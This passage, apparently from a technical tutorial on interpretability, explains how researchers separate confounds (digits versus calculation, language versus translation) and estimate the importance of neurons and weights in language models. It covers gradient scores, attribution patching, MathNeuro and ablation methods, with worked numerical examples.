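The score is positive, grouping Spanish prose with Spanish code, whenever language changes the activations more than code does, regardless of which property the researcher had in mind. Contrast localizers subtract group averages in the same way, so they have the same weakness. Their top-ranked neurons reflect whichever property changes the activations most.

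Each property's strength, estimated from the other pairs, predicted the winner of a new pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models. When the experimenters added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the property they wanted the model to learn, the model handled the last combination correctly in 69% of cases. Training on three of the four combinations works much better than training on two, but isn't always enough.

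### Using all four combinations

A two-by-two design includes all four. To separate digits from calculation, a researcher needs sums in digits ("The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 is"), the same sums in words, and two kinds of prompt that contain the same expressions but don't ask for the result. For example, the model could spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, or turn the words back into a formula. Here are invented average activations for one neuron:

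| | Calculation | No calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Number words | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The effect of digits is the average difference between the rows:

$$\frac{(2.0-0.2)+(1.9-0.1)}{2} = 1.8$$

The effect of calculation is the average difference between the columns:

$$\frac{(2.0-1.9)+(0.2-0.1)}{2} = 0.1$$

A researcher who compared only sums in digits with text that has neither digits nor calculation would get a difference of 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 and might conclude that this is an arithmetic neuron. That difference is always the sum of the effect of digits and the effect of calculation, and it doesn't show how much each contributes.

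It's worth reporting all four numbers as well as the two effects. Suppose another neuron has an activation of 2.0 for sums in digits and 0.1 in the other three cells. It responds only when digits and calculation occur together, so calculation raises its activation by 1.9 with digits but makes no difference with words. Its naive difference is also 1.9, and both of its effects are 0.95. From the effects alone, it would look like a neuron that responds half to digits and half to calculation.

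### The design in a real model

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used these four tasks on five models. They looked for circuits, which in their study are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The connections carry activations, so the results don't single out individual weights. For each task they kept the 2.5% of connections that scored highest on a gradient-based measure.

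To test a circuit, they ran the model on a prompt and replaced the signal on every connection outside the circuit with the signal from a different prompt, such as another sum. A score called faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The score is 1 if the preference is as strong as in the intact model and 0 if it is no stronger than when the model runs on only the other prompt. They also tested each circuit on the other tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with a purely grammatical task (choosing "is" or "are") in the last row.

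| Circuit found with | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Digits to words | Words to formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Digits to words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Words to formula | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The circuit for sums in words does as well on sums in digits as the circuit for digit sums does, 0.61 against 0.60. The circuit for spelling out the same expressions reaches 0.48. So, as Kisako and colleagues conclude, the circuits depend more on the task than on the symbols. The margin is modest, though. They suspect that the spelling circuits contain surplus connections because all circuits had to be the same size. When they took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits did worse on sums.

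The four tasks differ in more than whether they require calculation. Kisako and colleagues score only the first token of each answer. When the task is to convert an expression into words, the answer "two times one plus three" begins with "two", so a model can get that token right by reading only the first number. A sum requires all three numbers and both operators. Comparing the tasks therefore mixes the effect of calculation with the effect of using more of the prompt. They also scored the finished circuits on complete answers and found broadly similar patterns, but they had found those circuits using only the first token. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 91% of the sums in digits, 77% of the sums in words and all of the conversions.

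### Calculating a number or just producing one

Every arithmetic problem in these experiments has a number as its answer, so a block that only helps the model write numbers could be mistaken for one that calculates. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) designed two controls for this in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. Their main model was GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

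They asked the model two questions that differed only in their numbers. They saved the output of one block on the first question, inserted it while the model processed the second, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first question's answer. If $r$ is the answer to the first question, $r'$ the answer to the second, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the insertion, the indirect effect is

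$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)}+\frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right)-1$$

If the insertion raises the probability of $r$ from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of $r'$ from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect (IE) is (3 + 2)/2 − 1, or 1.5. The comparison between parts of the network uses the sum of log(IE + 1) over the MLP blocks in the second half of the network at the last token, divided by the same sum over all MLP blocks at all tokens. For arithmetic in digits, these late blocks account for 40.2% of the total.

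A block could have a large effect because it carries the two input numbers or because it carries the result. The first control separates these by changing the input numbers while keeping the result the same, as in 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late blocks' share fell to 4.4%. With number words, it fell from 27.8% to 4.5%. So the late blocks mostly carry information about the result, whether the numbers are written as digits or words.

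In the second control, the model only has to look up a number that is already in the prompt, as in "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The late blocks' share was 8.7% on these questions and 4.2% on factual questions, such as which country a city is the capital of. If these blocks mattered for sums only because they help to write numbers, they should have mattered for the lookup questions too.

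Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 output values of one late MLP block by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Two random lists of that size would share 9.8% of their values. The lists for arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words shared 50%, so half the list differed even though the two tasks looked alike at the level of whole blocks. Arithmetic shared 22% to 23% with looking up a number, and 9% to 10% with factual questions, which is chance level. The overlap with looking up a number is more than twice chance, so some of the values that matter for arithmetic probably have to do with numbers in general.

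Looking up a number is still easier than adding, and attention heads may do most of it by copying. It would also be useful to include a question such as "Which is larger, 25 or 7?", because it has digits and a numeric answer and requires comparing the numbers but not adding them.

### Neurons that help with sums but don't add

Even a neuron that passes such controls may not perform addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined what individual neurons contribute to arithmetic, mainly in Llama-3-8B, by inserting activations in much the same way, one neuron at a time. It found that about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of those layers' neurons, were enough for most of the model's performance on each of the four operations.

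Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation for many pairs of numbers. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights make the tokens for those numbers more likely. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", this neuron raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 171. Other neurons respond to an even first number, to certain digit patterns or to two identical numbers. The effects of many such neurons add up, and 158 gets the highest score. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple pattern.

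The neurons have a causal role. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other sums. So removing a neuron can make the model worse at subtraction even if the neuron's role is to recognise results in a certain range. Saying that such a neuron "subtracts" would be misleading, although the distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the neuron's input must already combine the two numbers somehow for it to recognise the range of the result.

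The choice of numbers is therefore another confound. A test set with no result above 100 would miss the neuron for results from 150 to 180. If only the subtractions had results in that range, any neuron for such results could look specific to subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. They sampled the problems for each operation separately, and divisions tend to have smaller results than additions, so some of this difference may come from the results. Comparing problems with the same result, such as 226 − 68, 100 + 58, 79 × 2 and 316 ÷ 2, which all equal 158, would show whether it does.

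In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the same neurons contribute to arithmetic in different formats. They ranked neurons in three Llama-3 models separately on bare expressions, Python code and word problems, and kept those that ranked high in all three formats. Removing these shared neurons damaged arithmetic in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. This makes it unlikely that the shared neurons respond only to a certain layout or to operator signs.

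The model solves some arithmetic problems in one format and gets them wrong in another. When Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one, they repaired over 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations repaired almost none. The researchers take this to mean that one shared mechanism fails in some formats because it is in the wrong state. But many of the shared neurons directly promote particular answers, so copying their activations also copies the answer. The result is good evidence that the same neurons write the answer in all three formats, and weaker evidence that they calculate it. All the prompts called for calculation and had a number as the answer, so we can't tell whether these neurons would also help with the question about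 the pens.

Some single neurons seem to respond partly to the size of a number and partly to how it is written. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* examines neurons that fire most strongly for numbers of a certain size, and compares their responses to digits ("17") and words ("seventeen"). In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between the two was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons, though the margin was small in one of the models.

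### Matched texts for translation

For translation into French, the obvious control is a prompt that makes the model write French without translating, such as repeating a French sentence. But then the input language differs too, English in one case and French in the other. A better design crosses the language the model reads with the language it writes:

| | Writes French | Writes English |
|---|---|---|
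| Reads English | Translation | Repetition |
| Reads French | Repetition | Translation |

The model translates when the input and output languages differ and repeats when they are the same, so the effect of translation is the average of the two translation cells minus the average of the two repetition cells. Each language appears once as input and once as output in each pair of cells. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 whenever the model writes French, and 0 otherwise, averages 1.0 in both pairs, so its translation effect is zero. Comparing only English-to-French translation with English repetition would give an effect of 2.0. The translation effect is also zero for a neuron that responds to reading English.

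A model asked to repeat a text can simply copy it. Summarising is a better control in this respect because the model has to understand the text and compose new sentences. Using the same names in every condition controls for units that copy names. That leaves the instruction words, which the researcher can replace with a few examples of the task.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, looked for the part of a model that starts a translation, mostly in the small model Gemma-2-2B. They studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes the model's activations at a given point as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large fixed set. Each direction, or feature, is a pattern in the activations, and the experiment doesn't show which weights produce it.

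The researchers first collected 1,004 candidate features, each active at one of three key positions in at least 60% of their translation prompts. They then kept the 45 whose directions lined up almost perfectly with the main direction of the candidates in the same layer. Setting strongly aligned features in layer 25 to zero raised the rate of unfaithful output by 48 percentage points. Unfaithful output includes answers in the wrong language, refusals and text on another subject. Setting poorly aligned features to zero had a negligible effect, although they too were active on most translation prompts. Frequent activity during translation is therefore a poor guide to which features the model uses to translate.

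In Wu and colleagues' equations, a feature adds to the activations along the same line whatever the text. Their alignment score can therefore only show whether different features in a layer point the same way, although they present alignment as a sign that a feature has a stable function across contexts. The evidence for these features has to come from the interventions.

The interventions rule out the target language as an explanation. The researchers found the features with English–Chinese prompts, but doubling the activation of one of them lowered the rate of unfaithful output not only in Chinese (19% to 10%) but also in Japanese (31% to 18%), Russian (29% to 16%) and Arabic (42% to 29%), which a feature for Chinese wouldn't do. However, the source language was always English, and the researchers didn't compare translation with another task. In their examples of failures, the model chats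 about the sentence or continues it instead of translating it. A feature that made the model carry out any instruction, including "summarise" or "repeat", could fix those failures just as well. The extra activation also made the model begin more often with labels such as "Translation:", which fits a feature for translation but could also come from a feature that makes the model announce whatever it is about to do. Amplifying the feature while asking for summaries would help decide between these explanations.

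### When the confound is part of the task

Even with better test sets, matching can lead a researcher to discard a neuron that written addition needs, because reading the digits is itself a step in the task. The first invented neuron in the digits-and-calculation design had a calculation effect of only 0.1, so a researcher who relied on that figure would discard it. But suppose removing the neuron lowers accuracy by 50 points both on sums in digits and on spelling out digits, and doesn't change accuracy in the two conditions with number words. The neuron is then necessary for sums in digits, though it isn't specific to calculation.

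The circuits in Qwen3-8B show the same pattern on a larger scale. The circuit for verb agreement recovers 0.24 of the model's performance on sums in digits, perhaps because it contains parts that almost every task needs. The circuit for spelling out expressions recovers 0.48, and the circuit for the sums themselves 0.60. The spelling-out circuit thus closes two thirds of the gap between the other two, although its task only involves reading numbers. Some of that gain may come from surplus connections, but some probably comes from reading numbers, which sums also require.

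A stricter control also removes more of the task from the comparison. If a researcher compares sums with novels, the difference includes everything that comes with sums. If the control is spelling out expressions, the comparison removes number reading, including the reading that addition depends on. Han and colleagues' pairs, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, can remove even more, because a neuron that recognises a sum and starts the calculation would respond equally to both. Someone who wants to delete the model's ability to add may need to find that neuron, so it makes sense to use both a loose and a strict control and report which ones each neuron passes.

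## Estimating importance from size, activity and gradients

Even with good test texts, checking every weight by deleting it would take far too long, because a model has billions of weights and researchers would have to run hundreds of sums after each deletion. Researchers instead calculate importance scores for all the weights or neurons at once. Each score is fast to calculate because it leaves something out, but that omission can lead researchers to pick the wrong weights.

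### Weight size times input activity

Engineers often prune a model, which means deleting weights to make it smaller and faster. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a score called Wanda for choosing which weights to delete. In each weight matrix, the weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $j$ and adds the result to output $i$. Its score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

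Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ at every token of sample text, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights of each output and doesn't retrain the model afterwards.

The score includes the inputs because, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains, a few of them consistently have much larger values than the rest. A weight of 0.02 on an input with a norm of 500 scores 10, while a weight of 0.5 on an input with a norm of 4 scores 2.

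Deleting $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ at each token by $W_{ij}$ times input $j$, so the score equals the size of that change. But it doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses output $i$. On arithmetic texts, the outgoing weights of the invented digit neuron D would score highly, although the model adds just as well without them.

### Weight times gradient

To find out whether a weight affects the answer, a researcher can use the gradient of the loss. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the right answer, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, deleting a weight $w$ would change the loss by

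$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Setting a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 to zero would increase the loss by an estimated 0.1. This first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line.

Adding up $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ over all of a neuron's outgoing weights gives the neuron's activation times its gradient, summed over the tokens. Shilov and colleagues used this kind of score for neurons, apart from the sign, so the first-order scores for weights and neurons are consistent.

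The same algebra shows what Wanda leaves out. If $g_i$ lists the gradients of the loss with respect to output $i$ at each token, then

$$\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| \le |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2 \cdot \|g_i\|_2$$

Wanda's score is the right-hand side without the last factor. That factor is the same for every weight that feeds output $i$, so omitting it doesn't change how those weights rank against one another. It can change the ranking of weights that feed different outputs, because one output may affect the answer much more than another.

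The first-order estimate can be wrong because the slope at a weight's current value may differ from the slope on the way to zero. Effects can also cancel across examples. If a weight helps with half the sums and harms the other half, its estimated effects can average out to zero. Cancellation is a particular problem on data like the training data, because training pushes the average gradient towards zero.

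### Fisher information

Squaring the gradients before averaging them prevents this cancellation. The Fisher information of a weight is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to an answer $y$ on input $x$:

$$F_w = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w}\right)^2\right]$$

If the gradient is 2 on one example and −2 on another, the average gradient is 0 but the Fisher information $F_w$ is 4. When a model is fully trained and its probabilities match the data, $F_w$ equals the average curvature of the loss. Deleting the weight then raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}F_w w^2$, which is 0.5 in this example if the weight is 0.5.

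Squaring also removes the sign, so a weight that makes right answers less likely can score as highly as one that makes them more likely. The complete Fisher information has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store for a large model, so researchers usually keep only the entries for single weights and ignore how weights interact. A high score on sums also doesn't distinguish the invented neuron S, which only sums need, from G, which everything needs.

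### Integrated gradients

A neuron can matter even when its gradient is zero, a problem researchers call saturation. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 2, and then stays at 0.9. If the activation is 4, the gradient is zero and so is the first-order estimate, but removing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.8.

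Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slope over the whole path from zero to the neuron's actual activation $\bar a$:

$$\text{IG} = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 0.4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.2, and multiplying it by 4 gives the correct answer, 0.8. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps.

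If only one neuron changes along the path, the integral equals $P(\bar a) - P(0)$, the effect of removing that neuron. But setting the neuron to zero and running the model once gives the same number with less computation. Integrated gradients saves time only if the researcher scales down many neurons together and calculates all their scores from the same runs. The scores then divide up the effect of removing the whole group, so a neuron's score may differ from the effect of removing it alone.

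Even an exact score for a single neuron doesn't account for other neurons that can replace it. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to keep the probability at 0.9. Removing just one changes nothing, so each scores zero, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B behave much like this.

### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) used integrated gradients to look for the neurons that individual facts depend on. For a prompt about a fact, such as the capital of Canada, the method scores each MLP neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer and keeps the neurons above a threshold. The paper claimed that a fact usually depends on two to five neurons, and that switching them off lowers the probability of the correct answer while hardly affecting other tokens.

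Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object that such neurons don't store knowledge. They applied the same method to grammatical agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, mainly in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. One neuron stood out for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of plural words that the search had not used, including "two", "both" and "several".

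But the probability of "scattered" also fell. English allows "scattered rioting", so the word doesn't require a plural noun, though it usually appears with one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together and doesn't represent a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons worked in 2% to 48% of cases.

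The number of neurons found is also a weak point. Niu and colleagues kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum in a certain share of the prompts, and adjusted that share until two to five neurons remained. A search like this will report a small set even if the fact depends on hundreds of neurons.

Finding grammar neurons with this method doesn't rule out neurons for facts, since a model could have both. Answers may also have rarely changed because the model has backups. Elhelo and colleagues later removed larger sets that included attention heads, and their results partly support each side. The removals did much more damage, so the units clearly had a role, but the damage was mostly limited to one question format. That fits Niu and colleagues' view that these units store patterns for producing certain tokens rather than knowledge the model can use everywhere.

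Scoring only the probability of the correct answer can also reward the wrong neurons, as Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. Suppose a neuron makes the model answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, raising the probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.1 to 0.2 each. The neuron then seems to double the chance of a right answer, whichever letter is correct. Li and colleagues instead use the correct option's share of the four probabilities, which stays at 0.25, so the neuron does not raise the score. They also ask each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a neuron can't score well just because the model happened to favour B.

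### Attribution patching

Stolfo and colleagues' technique of inserting activations from another question is called activation patching. It requires a separate run for every unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that one prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of the gradients. If a neuron has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the alternative, and $M$ is a score for the model's answer, the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is

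$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on "86 + 15" and 1 on "86 + 16", and the score for the first answer increases by 0.4 for each unit of activation. Replacing the first activation with the second should then lower the score by about 0.8. A neuron that fires equally on both prompts gets an estimate of zero, even if the model can't add without it. Attribution patching therefore finds neurons that carry the difference between the two prompts. It can't score a weight this way, because a weight has the same value on both prompts.

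Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the method misses important units. One is saturation, especially in attention. If a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change to its inputs has hardly any effect, so the gradient is close to zero. But a large change could make the head switch to another token. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

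The other reason is that a unit's effects can cancel. It can affect the answer both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If a 10% error puts the indirect effect at −9.9, the estimated total is only 0.1. To detect such cases, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

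They recommend using the scores to choose which units to test first, then actually patching the top candidates. This catches units whose importance was overestimated, but not those that score too low to be tested. They patch random groups of the remaining units to look for any that were missed.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the curvature of the final score with respect to the activation, the true effect is

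$$\Delta = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

They calculate the middle term with one more backward pass through the model and divide its size by that of $\hat\Delta$ to judge whether the estimate is reliable. If $\hat\Delta$ is 0.5 and the correction is −0.4, this ratio is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 0.1. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on a graphics processor at this scale. Correcting for the curvature at the neuron but not in the later layers made the estimates worse than no correction.

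The correction still treats each unit separately. The effect of changing two units together includes a term for their interaction, and 1,000 units form almost half a million pairs. Even a perfect ranking of single units can therefore miss a group whose members can compensate for one another's removal.

### MathNeuro

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tried to isolate the weights for mathematical reasoning with a method they call MathNeuro. It uses Wanda's score but looks for the highest values instead of the lowest. It adds up each weight's scores over a sample of maths problems, and separately over texts that test reading comprehension or general knowledge:

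$$S_{ij}^{\text{math}} = \sum_{k \in \text{math}} |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j^k\|_2, \qquad S_{ij}^{\text{other}} = \sum_{k \in \text{other}} |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j^k\|_2$$

In each layer, the method takes the top K% of weights for maths and discards those that are also in the top K% for the other texts. The remaining weights are the "math-specific" ones.

Christ and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The maths problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), and the other texts came from RACE (reading comprehension) or MMLU (general knowledge). Deleting the selected weights destroyed the models' ability to solve the maths problems. Accuracy on reading and general knowledge fell about as much as when the same number of random weights were deleted. Deleting all of the top K% of weights for maths ruined the other abilities too. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the selected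 weights made up 1.5% to 1.8% of the model.

They also multiplied the selected weights by 1.01 or 1.1 instead of deleting them. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3 to 6 percentage points, or 4% to 17% of the original accuracy. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the relative gain was 5% to 35%. Two random samples of at least 100 texts each gave lists that were about 95% the same.

The selection itself is weaker evidence than these results suggest. Dividing a weight's maths score by its score on the other texts gives

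$$\frac{S_{ij}^{\text{math}}}{S_{ij}^{\text{other}}} = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{math}} \|X_j^k\|_2}{\sum_{k \in \text{other}} \|X_j^k\|_2} = \frac{A_j}{B_j}$$

The weight cancels out, so the ratio is the same for every weight that reads input $j$ and depends only on how active that input is on the two kinds of text. The ratio doesn't include the model's answer, so the method would select weights in the same way for a model that got every problem wrong. For the matrix that reads the neurons' activations, $A_j$ and $B_j$ measure how active a neuron is, so the method compares activity in much the same way as the localizers do. It would treat the outgoing weights of D as strong candidates.

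The size of a weight only determines whether it passes the cut-offs. If these are $t_{\text{math}}$ and $t_{\text{other}}$, the method keeps a weight when

$$\frac{t_{\text{math}}}{A_j} \le |W_{ij}| < \frac{t_{\text{other}}}{B_j}$$

If $A_j$ is 10, $B_j$ is 5 and both cut-offs are 1, MathNeuro keeps weights between 0.1 and 0.2 in size. It discards a weight of 0.5, which scores 5 on maths and 2.5 on the other texts, because that weight is on both lists. So even if input $j$ really were used only for arithmetic, the method would discard its strongest connections whenever the input was also somewhat active on other texts.

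The agreement between samples doesn't help to distinguish digits from calculation, because every sample of GSM8K contains numbers.

The causal evidence therefore has to come from changing the weights, and the deletions provide the strongest such evidence. But the tests differ in more than their mathematical content. GSM8K requires a worked solution ending in a number, and its prompt includes eight solved examples, whereas RACE and MMLU are multiple-choice tests. In the example Christ and colleagues print, the damaged model writes an incoherent solution rather than making a calculation mistake. If the deleted weights mainly helped the model write long solutions, deleting them would lower its GSM8K score but not its multiple-choice scores.

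That explanation is less likely because deleting the weights also destroyed performance on MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, but mostly preserved the models' ability to predict ordinary text from Wikipedia. The weights could still be specific to numbers rather than to mathematics, because all the maths tests depend on numbers much more than the other tests do. Lookup questions like the one about Paul's pens would show which is true.

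The random baseline is also too easy to beat. The selected weights are large, have very active inputs, or both, which is true of few random weights. A stricter comparison would delete random weights with Wanda scores similar to those of the selected weights.

Christ and colleagues tried eight values of K and reported the best-performing one, which inflates any result. This matters little for the deletions, because the damage is so large. In the smallest Llama model, maths accuracy fell steadily until K reached about 5% and then levelled off. It matters more for the gains from scaling, because they also searched for the best multiplier. They tested on 200 GSM8K problems, so a gain of 3 points is only six more correct answers. Scaling random weights sometimes helped as well.

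### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues selected neurons by attribution patching, which does take the answer into account. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. For each task, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer and took the top 0.1% of those that supported the correct answer, which gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

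Han and colleagues measured the average losses of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains by selecting neurons with one task and disabling them while the model did another. On a sum such as 86 + 15, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from 86 + 16 rather than with zeros. The replacement activations push the model towards a specific wrong answer. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with two other kinds of removal. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

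| Domain of the neurons | Activations from the alternative prompt | Average activations | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The separation between domains appears with all three methods, so the misleading activations didn't create it. But they account for most of the damage, so a loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points is a better estimate of necessity than 25.9. The evidence is weaker still for social reasoning, where the difference between losses inside and outside the domain falls just short of statistical significance across the six models (p = 0.07).

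Besides the comparison with GPT-2, two checks suggest that shared vocabulary explains only part of the pattern. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by shared neurons, and the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts are in meaning gave 0.39. Even after the researchers adjusted for this similarity, neuron overlap was higher within domains than across them.

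### Why the localizers found less

Jamaa and colleagues selected units by activity and could not separate social from mathematical reasoning. Han and colleagues got a better result, which any of several differences between the studies could explain. They used a causal estimate, closely matched prompts and different tasks, and they selected neurons instead of layer outputs. They also removed a smaller share of units, in a more damaging way.

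Han and colleagues checked the last two themselves. Setting the neurons to zero, as Jamaa and colleagues did with their units, preserves the separation but makes the effects much smaller. For social reasoning, the losses are then 1.5 and 0.6 points, a difference that could easily go undetected in a study of 11 language models. Taking the top 1% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% also preserves the separation, with losses of 29.0 points within domains and 6.2 across them in Qwen2.5-32B. So neither the kind of removal nor the share of units can be the whole explanation, although zeroing the units may have hidden a small effect.

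These checks don't show whether the causal estimate itself produces the separation. One could test this by ranking the neurons by the difference in their activations on the same pairs of prompts, without multiplying by the gradient, and repeating the removals. If the separation disappeared, it would depend on the gradient. If it remained, the matched prompts or the choice of neurons as units would be a better explanation.

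Selecting units by activity has had some success with social reasoning. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used localizers to find theory-of-mind units in 20 models, then disabled those units. This didn't clearly lower performance on basic language tests, and the paper reports mild evidence that the units matter more for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words) than for language in general.

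## Removing parts of a model and measuring what is lost

An importance score predicts what happens when a unit is missing. In an ablation, the researcher runs the model without the unit and measures how much worse it does. Later layers still need a number from every neuron and a vector from every attention head, so the researcher has to put something in the unit's place. The measured damage depends on the replacement and can differ ninefold between choices.

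### What to put in the gap

The table lists the common replacements and the question that each one answers.

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | How well does the model do if the unit adds nothing? |
| The unit's average (mean ablation) | How well does it do if the unit's output is the same for every input? |
| The unit's value on a random other text (resampling) | How well does it do if the unit's output has nothing to do with this input? |
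| The unit's value on a matched prompt, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15 | Does the unit carry the difference between the two prompts? |

Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 when the answer to a sum is above 100, and 9 when it isn't. During training, the later layers adapted to a value near 10. Setting the neuron to zero moves it far outside its normal range, although the information lies in a difference of only 2. Setting it to its average, 10, removes the information and disturbs little else. Resampling sets it to 9 or 11 at random, so the later layers often receive a value that is within the normal range but wrong for that sum.

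Zeroing a neuron is equivalent to deleting its outgoing weights $w$, whereas mean ablation still adds the fixed vector $10w$. Zeroing is therefore the better test for someone who plans to delete the weights permanently. Mean ablation is better for finding out whether the weights pass on information about the input.

The average also depends on which texts are used to compute it. If another neuron's activation is 10 on every sum and 0 on everything else, its average over sums is 10, so replacing its activation on sums with that average changes nothing. Mean ablation over sums therefore misses a neuron whose role is to signal that the text is a sum. Replacing the activation with an average over ordinary text, where sums are rare, would reveal that role.

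Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To separate the two, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. No constant contains information about the current input, so the best one deletes just as much as any other, and any further damage comes from spoofing. Resampling can never do less damage than the best constant, because its expected damage is an average over many fixed values $a$:

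$$\Delta_{\text{resampling}} = E_a[\Delta(a)] \ge \min_a \Delta(a) = \Delta_{\text{best}}$$

A test on GPT-2 small used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, replacing the output with the constant that did the least damage caused 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its average, and 17.7% as much as resampling it from another input. So for a typical unit, most of the damage from all three common methods was spoofing, meaning that the replacement value disrupted later computation beyond the loss of the unit's information.

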